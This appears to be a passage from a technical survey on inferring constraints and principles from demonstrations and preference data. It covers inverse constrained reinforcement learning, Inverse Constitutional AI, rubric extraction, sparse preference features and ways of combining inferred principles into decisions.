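A robot that moves continuously has too many possible states to list. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of candidates with a neural network that gives every combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Their method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, alternates between training a simulated agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores and training the network to give lower scores to things that the agent does but the expert doesn't.

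The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Walking backwards was easier, but the rule forbade going more than three units back. The agent learned to perform as well as the expert. The researchers then applied the learned constraint to a simple point-shaped robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs, and both reached expert level. Constraints from two other methods also prevented all violations, but robots that followed them earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. Those constraints probably forbade too much, and counting violations alone would not have revealed this.

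The true rule in this experiment is a single condition, that x must not fall below −3. The learner's version is a set of network weights, which software can enforce but people can't check, as with a classifier trained on the clinic's table. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) criticizes such cost functions for the same reason, although people write the rules in the system it proposes.

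*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods tend to recover the set of states from which a violation has become unavoidable, rather than the expert's rule itself. For a car that must not hit a wall, that set includes every position from which the car can no longer brake in time. The set depends on how quickly the car can stop as well as where the wall is, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong for a heavier one.

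Many of these methods also need examples of unsafe behaviour, which are risky to collect outside a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using safe demonstrations to learn how the system responds to actions. The method then generates variations that would have earned more reward than the expert did, and treats those as examples of forbidden behaviour. In simulated robot tests, it learned safer behaviour than earlier methods that work from fixed data, and needed less data. Its output is still a neural network, but if the engineers already know the form of the rule, such as a circle of unknown radius, a related procedure can estimate the missing numbers instead.

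### Readable rules for robots

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) alternates in a similar way but learns a temporal-logic formula instead of a network. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates formulas, searches for one that every demonstration satisfies and that the agent's earlier behaviour breaks. The agent then learns to maximise reward while satisfying that formula, and the cycle repeats. Each navigation task used 20 demonstrations, and each of the other tasks used 100. The last column below shows how often behaviour that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule, for one learned formula per task.

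| Task | True rule | True rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red; avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the gripper and the hole during insertion | 11.2% |

In the first task, the true rule requires the agent to stay more than 0.2 units from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until it comes within 0.08 of green. The learned formula has nearly the same distances (0.205, 0.267 and 0.081) but applies both the red and blue limits only until the agent reaches green. An agent that starts beside green therefore satisfies the formula immediately and may then enter red. An engineer can find this loophole by reading the formula and close it by moving a bracket.

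Agents can often break the true rule even when the inferred formula is good. When Cho and colleagues trained agents for new environments, those inserting the peg broke the true rule in 63.3% of attempts, far more often than the 11.2% in the table. They attribute the high rate partly to a training method that lets the agent trade compliance for reward, and partly to counting even a momentary lapse as a violation. The rival methods did worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in all but one case. However, those that learn numerical constraints evaluate each moment separately and can't represent order, which puts them at a disadvantage on tasks about order.

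Real recordings also contain gaps and errors. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) consider several slightly altered versions of each recording and look for the shortest formula that fits at least one version of each. With uncertain data, their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. At the clinic, it could still learn the consent rule even if someone once forgot to tick the consent box.

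### When the observer misjudges the goal

Most of these methods assume that the observer knows what the expert wants. Suppose an observer at the clinic believes that clerks only want to deliver records quickly and that email takes two minutes, when it actually takes six because the scanner is at the other end of the building. The table uses the maximum-entropy model, with one unit of reward lost per minute.

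| Delivery | Minutes assumed | Predicted share | Actual minutes | Actual share without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2 | 66.5% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Counter | 3 | 24.5% | 3 | 70.5% |
| Post | 4 | 9.0% | 4 | 25.9% |

None of the 20 deliveries uses email. This favours a ban on email by about three billion to one under the observer's assumed times, but by only two to one under the actual times. The observer will conclude that email is banned when it is only inconvenient, and more demonstrations of the same kind will make this mistake look more certain. A clerk's dislike of email would have the same effect. If the observer instead thought email was slower than it is, the observer could miss a real ban.

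Observers can also be wrong about which options were available, for instance if they don't know that the clinic's email was down that month. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some of these mistakes are harmless, while others lead a robot to infer the opposite of the truth. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that people's behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models, so some error is unavoidable. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), even an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, although under certain assumptions the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. These three papers study how to infer goals, but constraint inference relies on the same models of behaviour.

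### Telling a dislike from a rule

The observer can learn the goal in a setting where the constraint is absent. Scobee and Sastry did this by first recording how their volunteers crossed the empty floor. A clinic rarely has a period without rules to compare with, but an observer could at least time the clerks instead of guessing how long their work takes.

Another approach is to infer the goal and the constraints together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mixed 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts. One preferred walking on grass and the other on rocks, and neither was allowed to enter water. Their algorithm groups the demonstrations, estimates each group's preferences, and adds a constraint only if it improves the fit to the demonstrations as a whole. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but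 also marked several ordinary cells that neither expert had a reason to visit. Grouping helps when people's preferences differ, but a dislike that everyone shares, such as every clerk's dislike of the walk to the scanner, can still be mistaken for a rule.

Inferring goals and constraints together also makes the problem more ambiguous, because many combinations of the two explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason most methods assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints.

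Watching the same people do different tasks can remove some of the ambiguity. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that learned constraints tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do, and use demonstrations of several tasks to narrow them. If the clerks email suppliers every day, neither a general dislike of email nor a general ban on it can explain why they don't email records. The clinic might still ban emailing records, or the clerks might avoid it because the scanner is a long walk away.

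An observer can separate those two explanations by finding a case where email would be much better than walking. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) treats constraints as penalties that people accept when the benefit is large enough. Suppose a surgeon needs a record within ten minutes and only email is fast enough. A clerk who merely finds the scanner inconvenient will send the email. If she refuses, there is probably a ban. If she sends it, there may still be a ban with an exception for emergencies, so the observer needs a case that is urgent for some other reason, such as a courier about to leave.

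## Extracting written principles from preference data

The methods in this section infer rules from preference pairs, which are recorded choices between two responses to a prompt. An observer at the clinic can list the ways a clerk might deliver a record, but two responses from a language model can differ in hundreds of ways at once, so nobody can write out the candidate rules in advance. The methods therefore either have a language model propose the rules or learn from the data how the responses differ.

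Developers collect such pairs mainly to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r. The network learns scores for which the probability that people choose A over B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Both methods store what they learn as unreadable network weights.

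In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary language, and a language model uses it to label which of two responses is better. The methods below do the reverse and infer principles from preference labels.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the task as compression. They look for the constitution c that maximizes

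agreement(original choices, choices that a model makes when it follows c),

where c may contain at most n principles and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Without the limit n, a list describing every pair and its winner would score perfectly.

Nobody can search all English sentences, so the method approximates the best list in five steps:

1. Generate: a language model sees one pair and the choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
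2. Cluster: an embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm sorts the principles into groups.
3. Sample: the method keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. Test: an annotator model decides, for every pair, whether each principle favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. Filter: the method drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that do not help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

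Suppose the clinic has a language model draft letters to patients, and the staff have chosen between two drafts 100 times.

| Principle: prefer the draft that... | Agrees with staff | Disagrees | Not relevant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names a person to contact | 20 | 2 | 78 | +18 |
| is shorter | 50 | 35 | 15 | +15 |
| leaves out other patients' details | 6 | 0 | 94 | dropped |

The score is the same P − N that Aleph uses for clauses. The principle about other patients matched the staff's choice in all six pairs it applies to, but the filter drops it because six pairs are too few. The filter is useful because a principle whose predictions are random would match all six one time in 64, so a few hundred useless candidates would include several with a perfect record. But the counts can't distinguish a principle that matched by chance from an important one that rarely applies.

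To check the finished constitution, a language model acting as executor reads the whole list of principles and chooses a response for each pair. The model must resolve any conflicts between principles itself.

### Planted rules and reversed choices

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on choices that followed principles they had picked themselves. They made three datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs per principle. The principles in the first were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry, matters on which a language model should have no strong default. Those in the second were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers, and those in the third were the reverse.

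The constitutions often came close to the planted principles. On the cats-and-dogs and reversed datasets, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced the choices better with a constitution than when the researchers just asked it for the best response. On the truthful-and-polite dataset, it agreed with most choices either way. This is an easy test because each choice follows one simple rule that a model could easily state.

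Real choices are harder to use as a test because language models already match many human preferences, so a constitution can add little. The researchers therefore took AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with four human judgments each, and reversed the majority's choices. They extracted a constitution from 324 pairs and tested it on the other 324. GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed choices with the constitution and 34% without it.

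The gain is large, but a crude rule could produce most of it. A model that always did the opposite of GPT-4o's default would match about 66%. So the result is good evidence that GPT-4o can follow written principles that go against its defaults, but weaker evidence that the constitution captured much detail. Following the principles is still not trivial, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions written by GPT-4o in a smaller version of the test.

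The researchers also removed parts of the method to test which mattered. Dropping the testing and filtering steps hurt most. Agreement fell on all four datasets in this experiment, and it was no better than guessing on the two with reversed choices. Many of the principles a model proposes from one pair are evidently wrong about the others. Removing near-duplicates helped on two datasets and hurt on two. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating a principle may strengthen it when the model's defaults strongly oppose it. If so, the repetition is part of the instruction, even though a human reader would ignore it.

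The researchers also wrote personal constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers, based on 9 choices from one user and 12 from the other. Each constitution worked for its own user and not for the other, but there were too few choices to hold any back for testing. If a principle's picks were random, it would match all 9 of the first user's choices one time in 512. Among 400 such principles, there is a better than even chance that at least one would match them all.

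These experiments relied mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. Current models would probably write better principles and apply them more reliably. But Clifford and colleagues measured an average accuracy of about 65% across six models, some as recent as GPT-5.4-mini, so the age of the models is probably not the only limit.

### Better candidates

The later steps can discard a bad principle but can't improve it, so the result depends heavily on the principles the model first proposes. Henneking and Beger (2025) found in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* that many proposals were too specific. One was to choose the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Random sampling could then pick such a principle to represent a group of better ones.

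They tried two improved versions. The first version prompts the model for more general principles and keeps the principle nearest the centre of each group. The second version groups the pairs before the model proposes any principles. For each pair, it computes the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, separately for content, style and sentiment. It then puts three pairs with similar differences into one prompt, so that the model has to look for a principle behind all three. The table shows how many choices each version reproduced, with a fixed list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, as a control.

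| Test data | Original method | General prompt, central principle | Pairs grouped first | Irrelevant principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs written to follow five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| 500 pairs with clearly different quality ratings | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| 500 ordinary pairs from a dataset on harmlessness | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

Grouping the pairs helped when the two responses clearly differed in quality. On the ordinary pairs, neither change made any difference, and all three versions beat the principles about cats and dogs by only about four points. Henneking and Beger note that the responses in this dataset differ so subtly that people also struggle to guess which one was chosen. Better clustering can't recover a rule from choices that contain so little information about it.

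Records that include more than the annotator's choice can help more. Adding the responses' quality ratings to the prompt raised the general-prompt version from 73.8% to 76.8%. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) uses the reasons that annotators wrote down. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses politely ask what that means. The annotator chose the longer response and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. A model given only the choice might propose "prefer the more detailed response" instead.

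Their method turns such reasons into principles and adds others from people's general statements about how AI should behave. It also replaces random sampling with a summary of the five most central principles in each group. In a survey, participants preferred the resulting constitution to one from the original method. This preference is a good reason to adopt the constitution as a policy, but it doesn't show that the constitution describes past choices well.

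Most preference datasets don't include annotators' written reasons for their choices. To substitute for them, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, have a language model play several personas who debate each pair. They then derive principles from all the competing explanations in the debate instead of from a single guess. On two benchmarks of creative work, these principles predicted people's choices better on average than those of earlier methods. The personas can widen the range of possible explanations, but their arguments are still guesses about what the annotators were thinking.

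### Rubrics as training rewards

A constitution applies the same list of principles to every prompt, although a good bedtime story and good advice about chest pain have little in common. A rubric is a set of scoring criteria that can be specific to one prompt. In 2025 and 2026, several groups extracted rubrics from preference pairs to train models with them.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and ask what distinguishes them. The model writes a rubric of hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt such as a word limit, and principles, which are general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the model picks the response that was originally chosen. They use these rubrics to train one model that writes rubrics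 for new prompts and another that judges responses by them.

Their 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1% across a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best reward model of similar size. The untrained base model scored 57.7% when prompted to write and apply rubrics, so the gain came from training on the filtered rubrics, not just from writing criteria down. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model that reasons before judging became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. To address this, *C2* includes both helpful and misleading rubrics in the training data.

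Checking a rubric against the original choice catches only some bad rubrics. On a single pair, a rubric that picks a response at random passes half the time, and a model that has already seen the answer can easily write a rubric that passes for the wrong reason. For instance, "Prefer the more detailed response" would pass on the flurk example. *CDRRM* (2026) uses the same kind of check but first has a model describe the differences between the two responses, so that the rubric starts from facts about them, though a wrong criterion based on a real difference can still pass.

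OpenRubrics used existing reward models, not people, to rank responses to scientific and medical prompts. The rubrics for those prompts therefore describe the qualities that the reward models rank highly.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extract a general set of criteria from only 70 pairs. For each pair, a model proposes criteria, checks whether they lead to the original choice, and revises them up to ten times if they don't. The method then selects a varied subset by maximizing a quantity called the coding rate:

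C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)).

Here E is a matrix whose columns are the embeddings of the m selected criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, which the researchers set to 0.5. C grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion gives ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a criterion with an unrelated embedding raises it to ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. The method keeps adding the criterion that raises C most until further additions barely increase it. It ended with about 60 criteria, which it arranged under five headings.

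This removes duplicates better than random sampling does, but C measures only variety, so a criterion that would decide half of all choices counts no more than one that would decide only a few. The table gives the average accuracy of three judges on four benchmarks, using criteria taken from human choices.

| Judge | No rubric | Inverse Constitutional AI | Criteria from 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
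| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that human preferences compress very well, because a judge using a rubric drawn from 70 pairs beat a reward model of the same size (82.0%) trained on 26 million. But a different reward model scored 90.9%, higher than any judge with a rubric. The smallest judge reached 81.8% without a rubric, and the rubric added less than three points. Criteria drawn from GPT-4's choices worked almost as well as those drawn from human choices. These results suggest that the rubric mostly spells out standards the judge already had. The benchmarks test whether a judge can identify the better response in general, and a rubric can improve that score without describing the preferences of the particular people whose choices produced it.

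The rubric did well as a source of training rewards. A judge using the rubric labeled pairs of responses to real users' prompts, and the researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those labels with DPO. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the trained model won 54.2% of comparisons, and 57.0% after a correction for style. A model trained on a conventional reward model's labels won 55.1%, and 50.3% after the same correction. The conventional labels apparently rewarded length and formatting more than the rubric did.

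*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate images and other media. A judge uses the learned rubrics to compare two outputs, and the preferred output receives a fixed reward while the other receives a fixed penalty. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also fits a weight to each criterion so that preferred responses outscore rejected ones by a clear margin. A developer can then see which criteria applied to a response and how much each contributed to its score.

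### Starting from the differences

In all of these methods a language model guesses why somebody made a choice, and a pattern that no model thinks of never becomes a candidate. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, avoid this by first learning how the two responses in each pair tend to differ, without looking at the choices. Their method works as follows:

1. Subtract: an embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and the method subtracts response B's numbers from response A's.
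2. Find features: a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this difference from 32 numbers, of which only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. This restriction pushes each number to represent one recurring kind of difference. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
3. Name: a language model reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those judgments correlate with its values.
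4. Regress: for each remaining feature z, the researchers fit

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count. They rescale z so that its standard deviation is 1. If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds that people choose A by e^0.4, or about 1.5, which turns an even chance into about 60%. The length term matters because people often choose longer responses. If responses with bulleted lists tend to be longer, a regression without this term would credit the lists with an effect that belongs to length.

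Naming is the weakest step. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed the check, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data. The mean correlation between descriptions and features was only 0.33, so a name like "uses emojis" is best treated as a rough label, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading some of the pairs before relying on it.

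To measure how much the features explain, the researchers used all of them together to predict people's choices and compared the result with a reward model they had trained on the same data. They report the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random pair in which people chose A higher than a random pair in which they chose B. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
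|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

About four active features per pair thus recover two thirds of what the reward model can predict. The result applies to matters of taste and judgment, because the researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math questions. Embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

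The poor result on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, comes more from the embeddings than from the 32 features. A predictor that uses all 1,536 numbers in the embeddings reaches only 0.647, so most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied. The embeddings describe the responses without the prompt, but the same sentence can be a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another. Adding terms that combine prompt and response raised that predictor's score to 0.674.

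### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable preferences, the features that differ within a dataset's pairs, and expressed preferences, the features that predict people's choices. A preference can be expressed in the data only if it is measurable. If an attribute never differs within a pair, the difference z is always zero, so βz is zero whatever the weight β. A strong preference for the attribute and a strong dislike of it then fit the choices equally well.

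Reward models also miss any attribute that adds the same amount to r(A) and r(B), because it cancels out of r(A) − r(B). In Inverse Constitutional AI, the annotator model would mark a principle about that attribute as irrelevant to every pair.

Bell and colleagues warn that rules a model already follows seldom show up in people's choices between its responses. When they compared the reasons people gave for particular choices with people's general statements about AI, safety and fairness came up much more often in the general statements. If the model that drafts the clinic's letters never mentions another patient, even ten thousand of the staff's choices between drafts would not reveal that they would reject a letter that did. A developer who used those choices to train a new model might leave out the clinic's most important rule without noticing. To find such rules, the developer can ask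 people directly or write pairs of responses that differ in the attribute, much as the auditor asks about a stranger's telephone call.

Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can examine them before paying annotators to choose between responses. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the datasets provide evidence about different rules because their responses vary in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues.

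The responses may differ in ways that the list of 32 features does not include. The autoencoder found 24 distinct features in Community Alignment when set to 32 features and 72 when set to 128, although a larger share of the 128 were redundant or hard to interpret.

### What each approach finds and costs

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. For each dataset, they took the top ten sparse features from their method and the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. They then tested whether each feature or principle helped predict choices after controlling for length and the other nine from the same method. Of the 50 features, 43 had a statistically significant effect, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both lists were included in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, so each method found some patterns that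 the other missed.

The sparse features tended to be specific, while the principles were broader, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics". Counting significant effects favours a method that splits preferences into many pieces. An auditor looking for oddities in a dataset would want those pieces, but someone writing instructions for a new model might find the broad principles more useful. A rubric can be even more specific because it can include the requirements of a single prompt.

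The approaches also need different amounts of data and computation. Inverse Constitutional AI can work from a few dozen pairs, but it tests every candidate principle on every pair. In one of Findeis and colleagues' larger experiments, 400 candidates and 1,000 pairs required 400,000 votes, though one answer from the annotator model can contain several votes. The sparse-feature method checks up to five descriptions of each of 32 features on 300 pairs, so it needs at most 48,000 judgments for a dataset of any size. But it needs a large dataset for the autoencoder, which also makes its descriptions more reliable. Inverse Constitutional AI would be more practical for the clinic's 100 pairs of letters.

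Extracting a rubric can take as few as 70 pairs, but applying it takes a lot of computation. A language model has to judge each new pair of responses, and Xie and colleagues had it judge each pair five times and take a vote to get the best results from the rubric. By contrast, once the autoencoder is trained and the regression is fitted, scoring a new pair takes two embeddings and a little arithmetic.

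All these methods usually pool many people's choices, so a principle that holds for the group can be wrong for some of its members. In Community Alignment, annotators on the whole clearly preferred lists to prose. The effect of prose, β, averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators. If the effect is normally distributed, about one in five annotators preferred prose, and a model that follows the pooled rule would still give them lists.

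## Turning a list of rules into decisions

Suppose the clinic has kept two principles inferred from its staff's choices between draft letters: prefer the draft that names a person to contact, and prefer the shorter draft. In a new pair, draft A names a contact and draft B is shorter. The principles favour different drafts, and the list gives no way to decide which principle takes priority.

Clifford and colleagues divide the work between a discoverer, which proposes the principles, an annotator, which votes on what each principle implies for a pair, and an executor, which turns the list or the votes into one decision. If a constitution reproduces 65% of people's choices, that figure measures the constitution and its executor together, which they call a constitution-executor system. Two clinics with the same list could still send different letters if they used different executors.

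### Five executors

Clifford and colleagues compare five executors:

- A language-model judge reads the whole list and both responses, and picks one.
- A majority vote counts the annotator's votes.
- A priority order ranks the principles by how often they matched people's choices in the training data, and follows the highest-ranked one that applies.
- A decision tree checks the vote on one principle at a time. Each result determines which principle it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision.
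- Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

Anyone with the votes can recompute the result of the last four, but nobody can see how the judge weighed one principle against another.

Adding a third principle to the clinic's list, "prefer the draft with plainer words", shows how executors can disagree. Draft B is plainer as well as shorter.

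| Principle: prefer the draft that... | Agreed with staff | Disagreed | Accuracy | Vote on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names a person to contact | 20 | 2 | 91% | A |
| uses plainer words | 45 | 30 | 60% | B |
| is shorter | 50 | 35 | 59% | B |

The majority vote picks B by two to one. The priority order picks A, because the principle about contacts has the best record.

The priority order is probably right on these numbers. If the principles' errors are independent, the first principle favours A by 10 to 1, while the other two together favour B by only (45/30) × (50/35), or about 2.1 to 1. But six principles as good as the one about plain words would together favour B by about 11 to 1 (1.5^6), and a priority order would still result in A. The errors may also not be independent. Short drafts tend to use plain words, so a majority vote may count one advantage twice.

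### How much the executor matters

Clifford and colleagues tested the executors in 18 configurations, using three preference datasets and six language models. For each configuration they chose up to 30 principles, adding at each step the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. The table gives average results on held-out pairs, first for principles from the original method and then for those from a refined version called ICAI+.

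| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. Since each pair has only two responses, exactly one method was right each time, and their accuracies imply that it was the judge in about 57% of these cases. The judge's advantage is therefore small, and some of it may come from the judge's own preferences. Overfitting also hurt the majority vote, which scored 69.5% on the training pairs used to optimise the list but almost nine points less on new ones,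 while the judge lost only two points.

ICAI+ changes only how the discoverer arrives at its principles. In most of the runs it worked as follows:

1. The discoverer proposes candidates from sampled pairs, as before.
2. The annotator tries each candidate on up to 100 training pairs. The method drops a candidate early if it applies to almost none of them or if its accuracy is below 55%.
3. If the accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer sees some pairs that the principle got right and some that it got wrong, and writes a more precise version. This version joins the candidates.
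4. The process repeats until 50 principles have passed.

The original method produced principles as narrow as a preference for more specific hashtags. ICAI+ produced broader principles with conditions, such as a preference for concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". On average, a chosen principle from ICAI+ applied to about 50% of held-out pairs, compared with about 17% for the original method.

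The majority vote became more accurate in 16 of the 18 configurations. Both exceptions used GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. The judge gained only one point on average, probably because it was already supplying some of the missing conditions. With refined principles, the clinic could replace the judge with a vote count that any clerk can check, and lose about one point of accuracy.

Agreement between executors is still weak evidence that a decision is right. With the refined principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 78.4% of pairs, but their shared answer matched people's choices in only about 69% of those.

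### Counting and ranking

A decision tree can represent any way of combining votes, but it needs an enormous number of leaves to represent a majority vote. Suppose d principles all apply to a pair, where d is odd. A leaf can safely pick A only if the path to it has already found (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could all go to B. That leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes unchecked, so one leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes. A wins in half of the 2^d possible combinations. The number of leaves that pick A must therefore be at least

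2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2).

A priority order over d principles needs only 2d + 1 leaves. At each principle, the tree stops if the vote is for A or B and moves on if the principle doesn't apply. This gives two leaves per principle, plus one for pairs to which no principle applies. With 29 principles, a priority order needs 59 leaves, while a majority vote needs at least 16,384.

People keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid fitting noise, but a small tree can represent a ranking of principles much more easily than a vote count. Consistent with this, the trees learned with refined principles agreed with the priority order on 95.5% of pairs and with the majority vote on 83.7%. Boosted trees, which can approximate a count by adding up many small trees, matched the majority vote's accuracy. If an auditor trains a small tree on the staff's choices and finds a strict ranking,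 the staff may not have used one, because the tree would probably look like a ranking even if they weighed all the principles together.

In a majority vote, poor principles can outvote good ones. On the Chatbot Arena data, the vote became less accurate once the list grew beyond 20 to 30 principles.

### One principle, several readings

Every executor except the judge depends on the annotator's votes, and models often vote differently on the same principle. Clifford and colleagues took ten original principles from each of the six models and had all six annotate them. Two models agreed about whether a principle applied to a pair 82.8% of the time. When both voted that it applied, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

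Different models agreed with one another 72.2% of the time on average, while a single model that annotated the same pairs twice agreed with its own earlier votes only 80.5% of the time, even with the setting meant to minimise randomness. So only about 8 of the 28 points of disagreement between models exceed what one model shows with itself, although Clifford and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the disagreement to different readings of the principles. GPT-5.4-nano also lowers the average, since the other five models agreed with one another about 75% of the time.

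Refinement hardly helped here. With ICAI+ principles, agreement on votes was 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%. A condition such as "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy" can prevent a conflict between two principles, but it moves some of the ambiguity from the executor to the annotator, who has to decide how much detail is excessive.

The annotator's instructions also include the line "When uncertain, choose the one that fits better overall", so even a plain vote count may reflect judgments that aren't in the principles. If the clinic replaces its annotator model, it may get different letters from the same principles and executor, so it should first test the new model on old pairs of drafts.

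### Learning priorities from decided cases

The priority order above ranks principles by their overall records, which may not reflect how people decide when two principles conflict. Common-law courts learn priorities from the conflicts themselves, because each decision constrains later ones. John Horty proposed a logic for this in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) and developed it in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). In his account, a decision ranks the winning reasons above the losing ones, and later decisions must be consistent with that ranking.

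A case in this model consists of the relevant facts, the outcome and the reason given for it. Each fact favours one side, and the reason is made up of one or more facts that favour the winner. The decision then ranks V above U whenever

- U is a set of facts from the case that favour the loser, and
- V is a set of facts that favour the winner and include the whole of the stated reason.

Suppose a hospital treating a patient in an emergency asks the clinic for the patient's record, but the patient once refused in writing to have it released. The supervisor releases the record and gives the emergency as her reason. She has ranked an emergency above a written refusal, which affects later requests.

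| Later request | May the desk refuse? |
|---|---|
| Emergency and written refusal, from a hospital that does not treat the patient | No. The written refusal is the only ground for refusing, and an emergency outranks it. |
| Emergency and written refusal, from a caller who cannot prove his identity | Yes, if the stated reason includes the lack of proof. |
| Written refusal and no emergency, from a hospital that treats the patient | Yes. Nobody has ranked treating the patient above a written refusal. |

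In the second and third rows, the desk may also release the record, since no earlier decision forbids it. Lawyers call the move in the second row "distinguishing" a precedent, which means pointing to a relevant fact that was absent from the earlier case.

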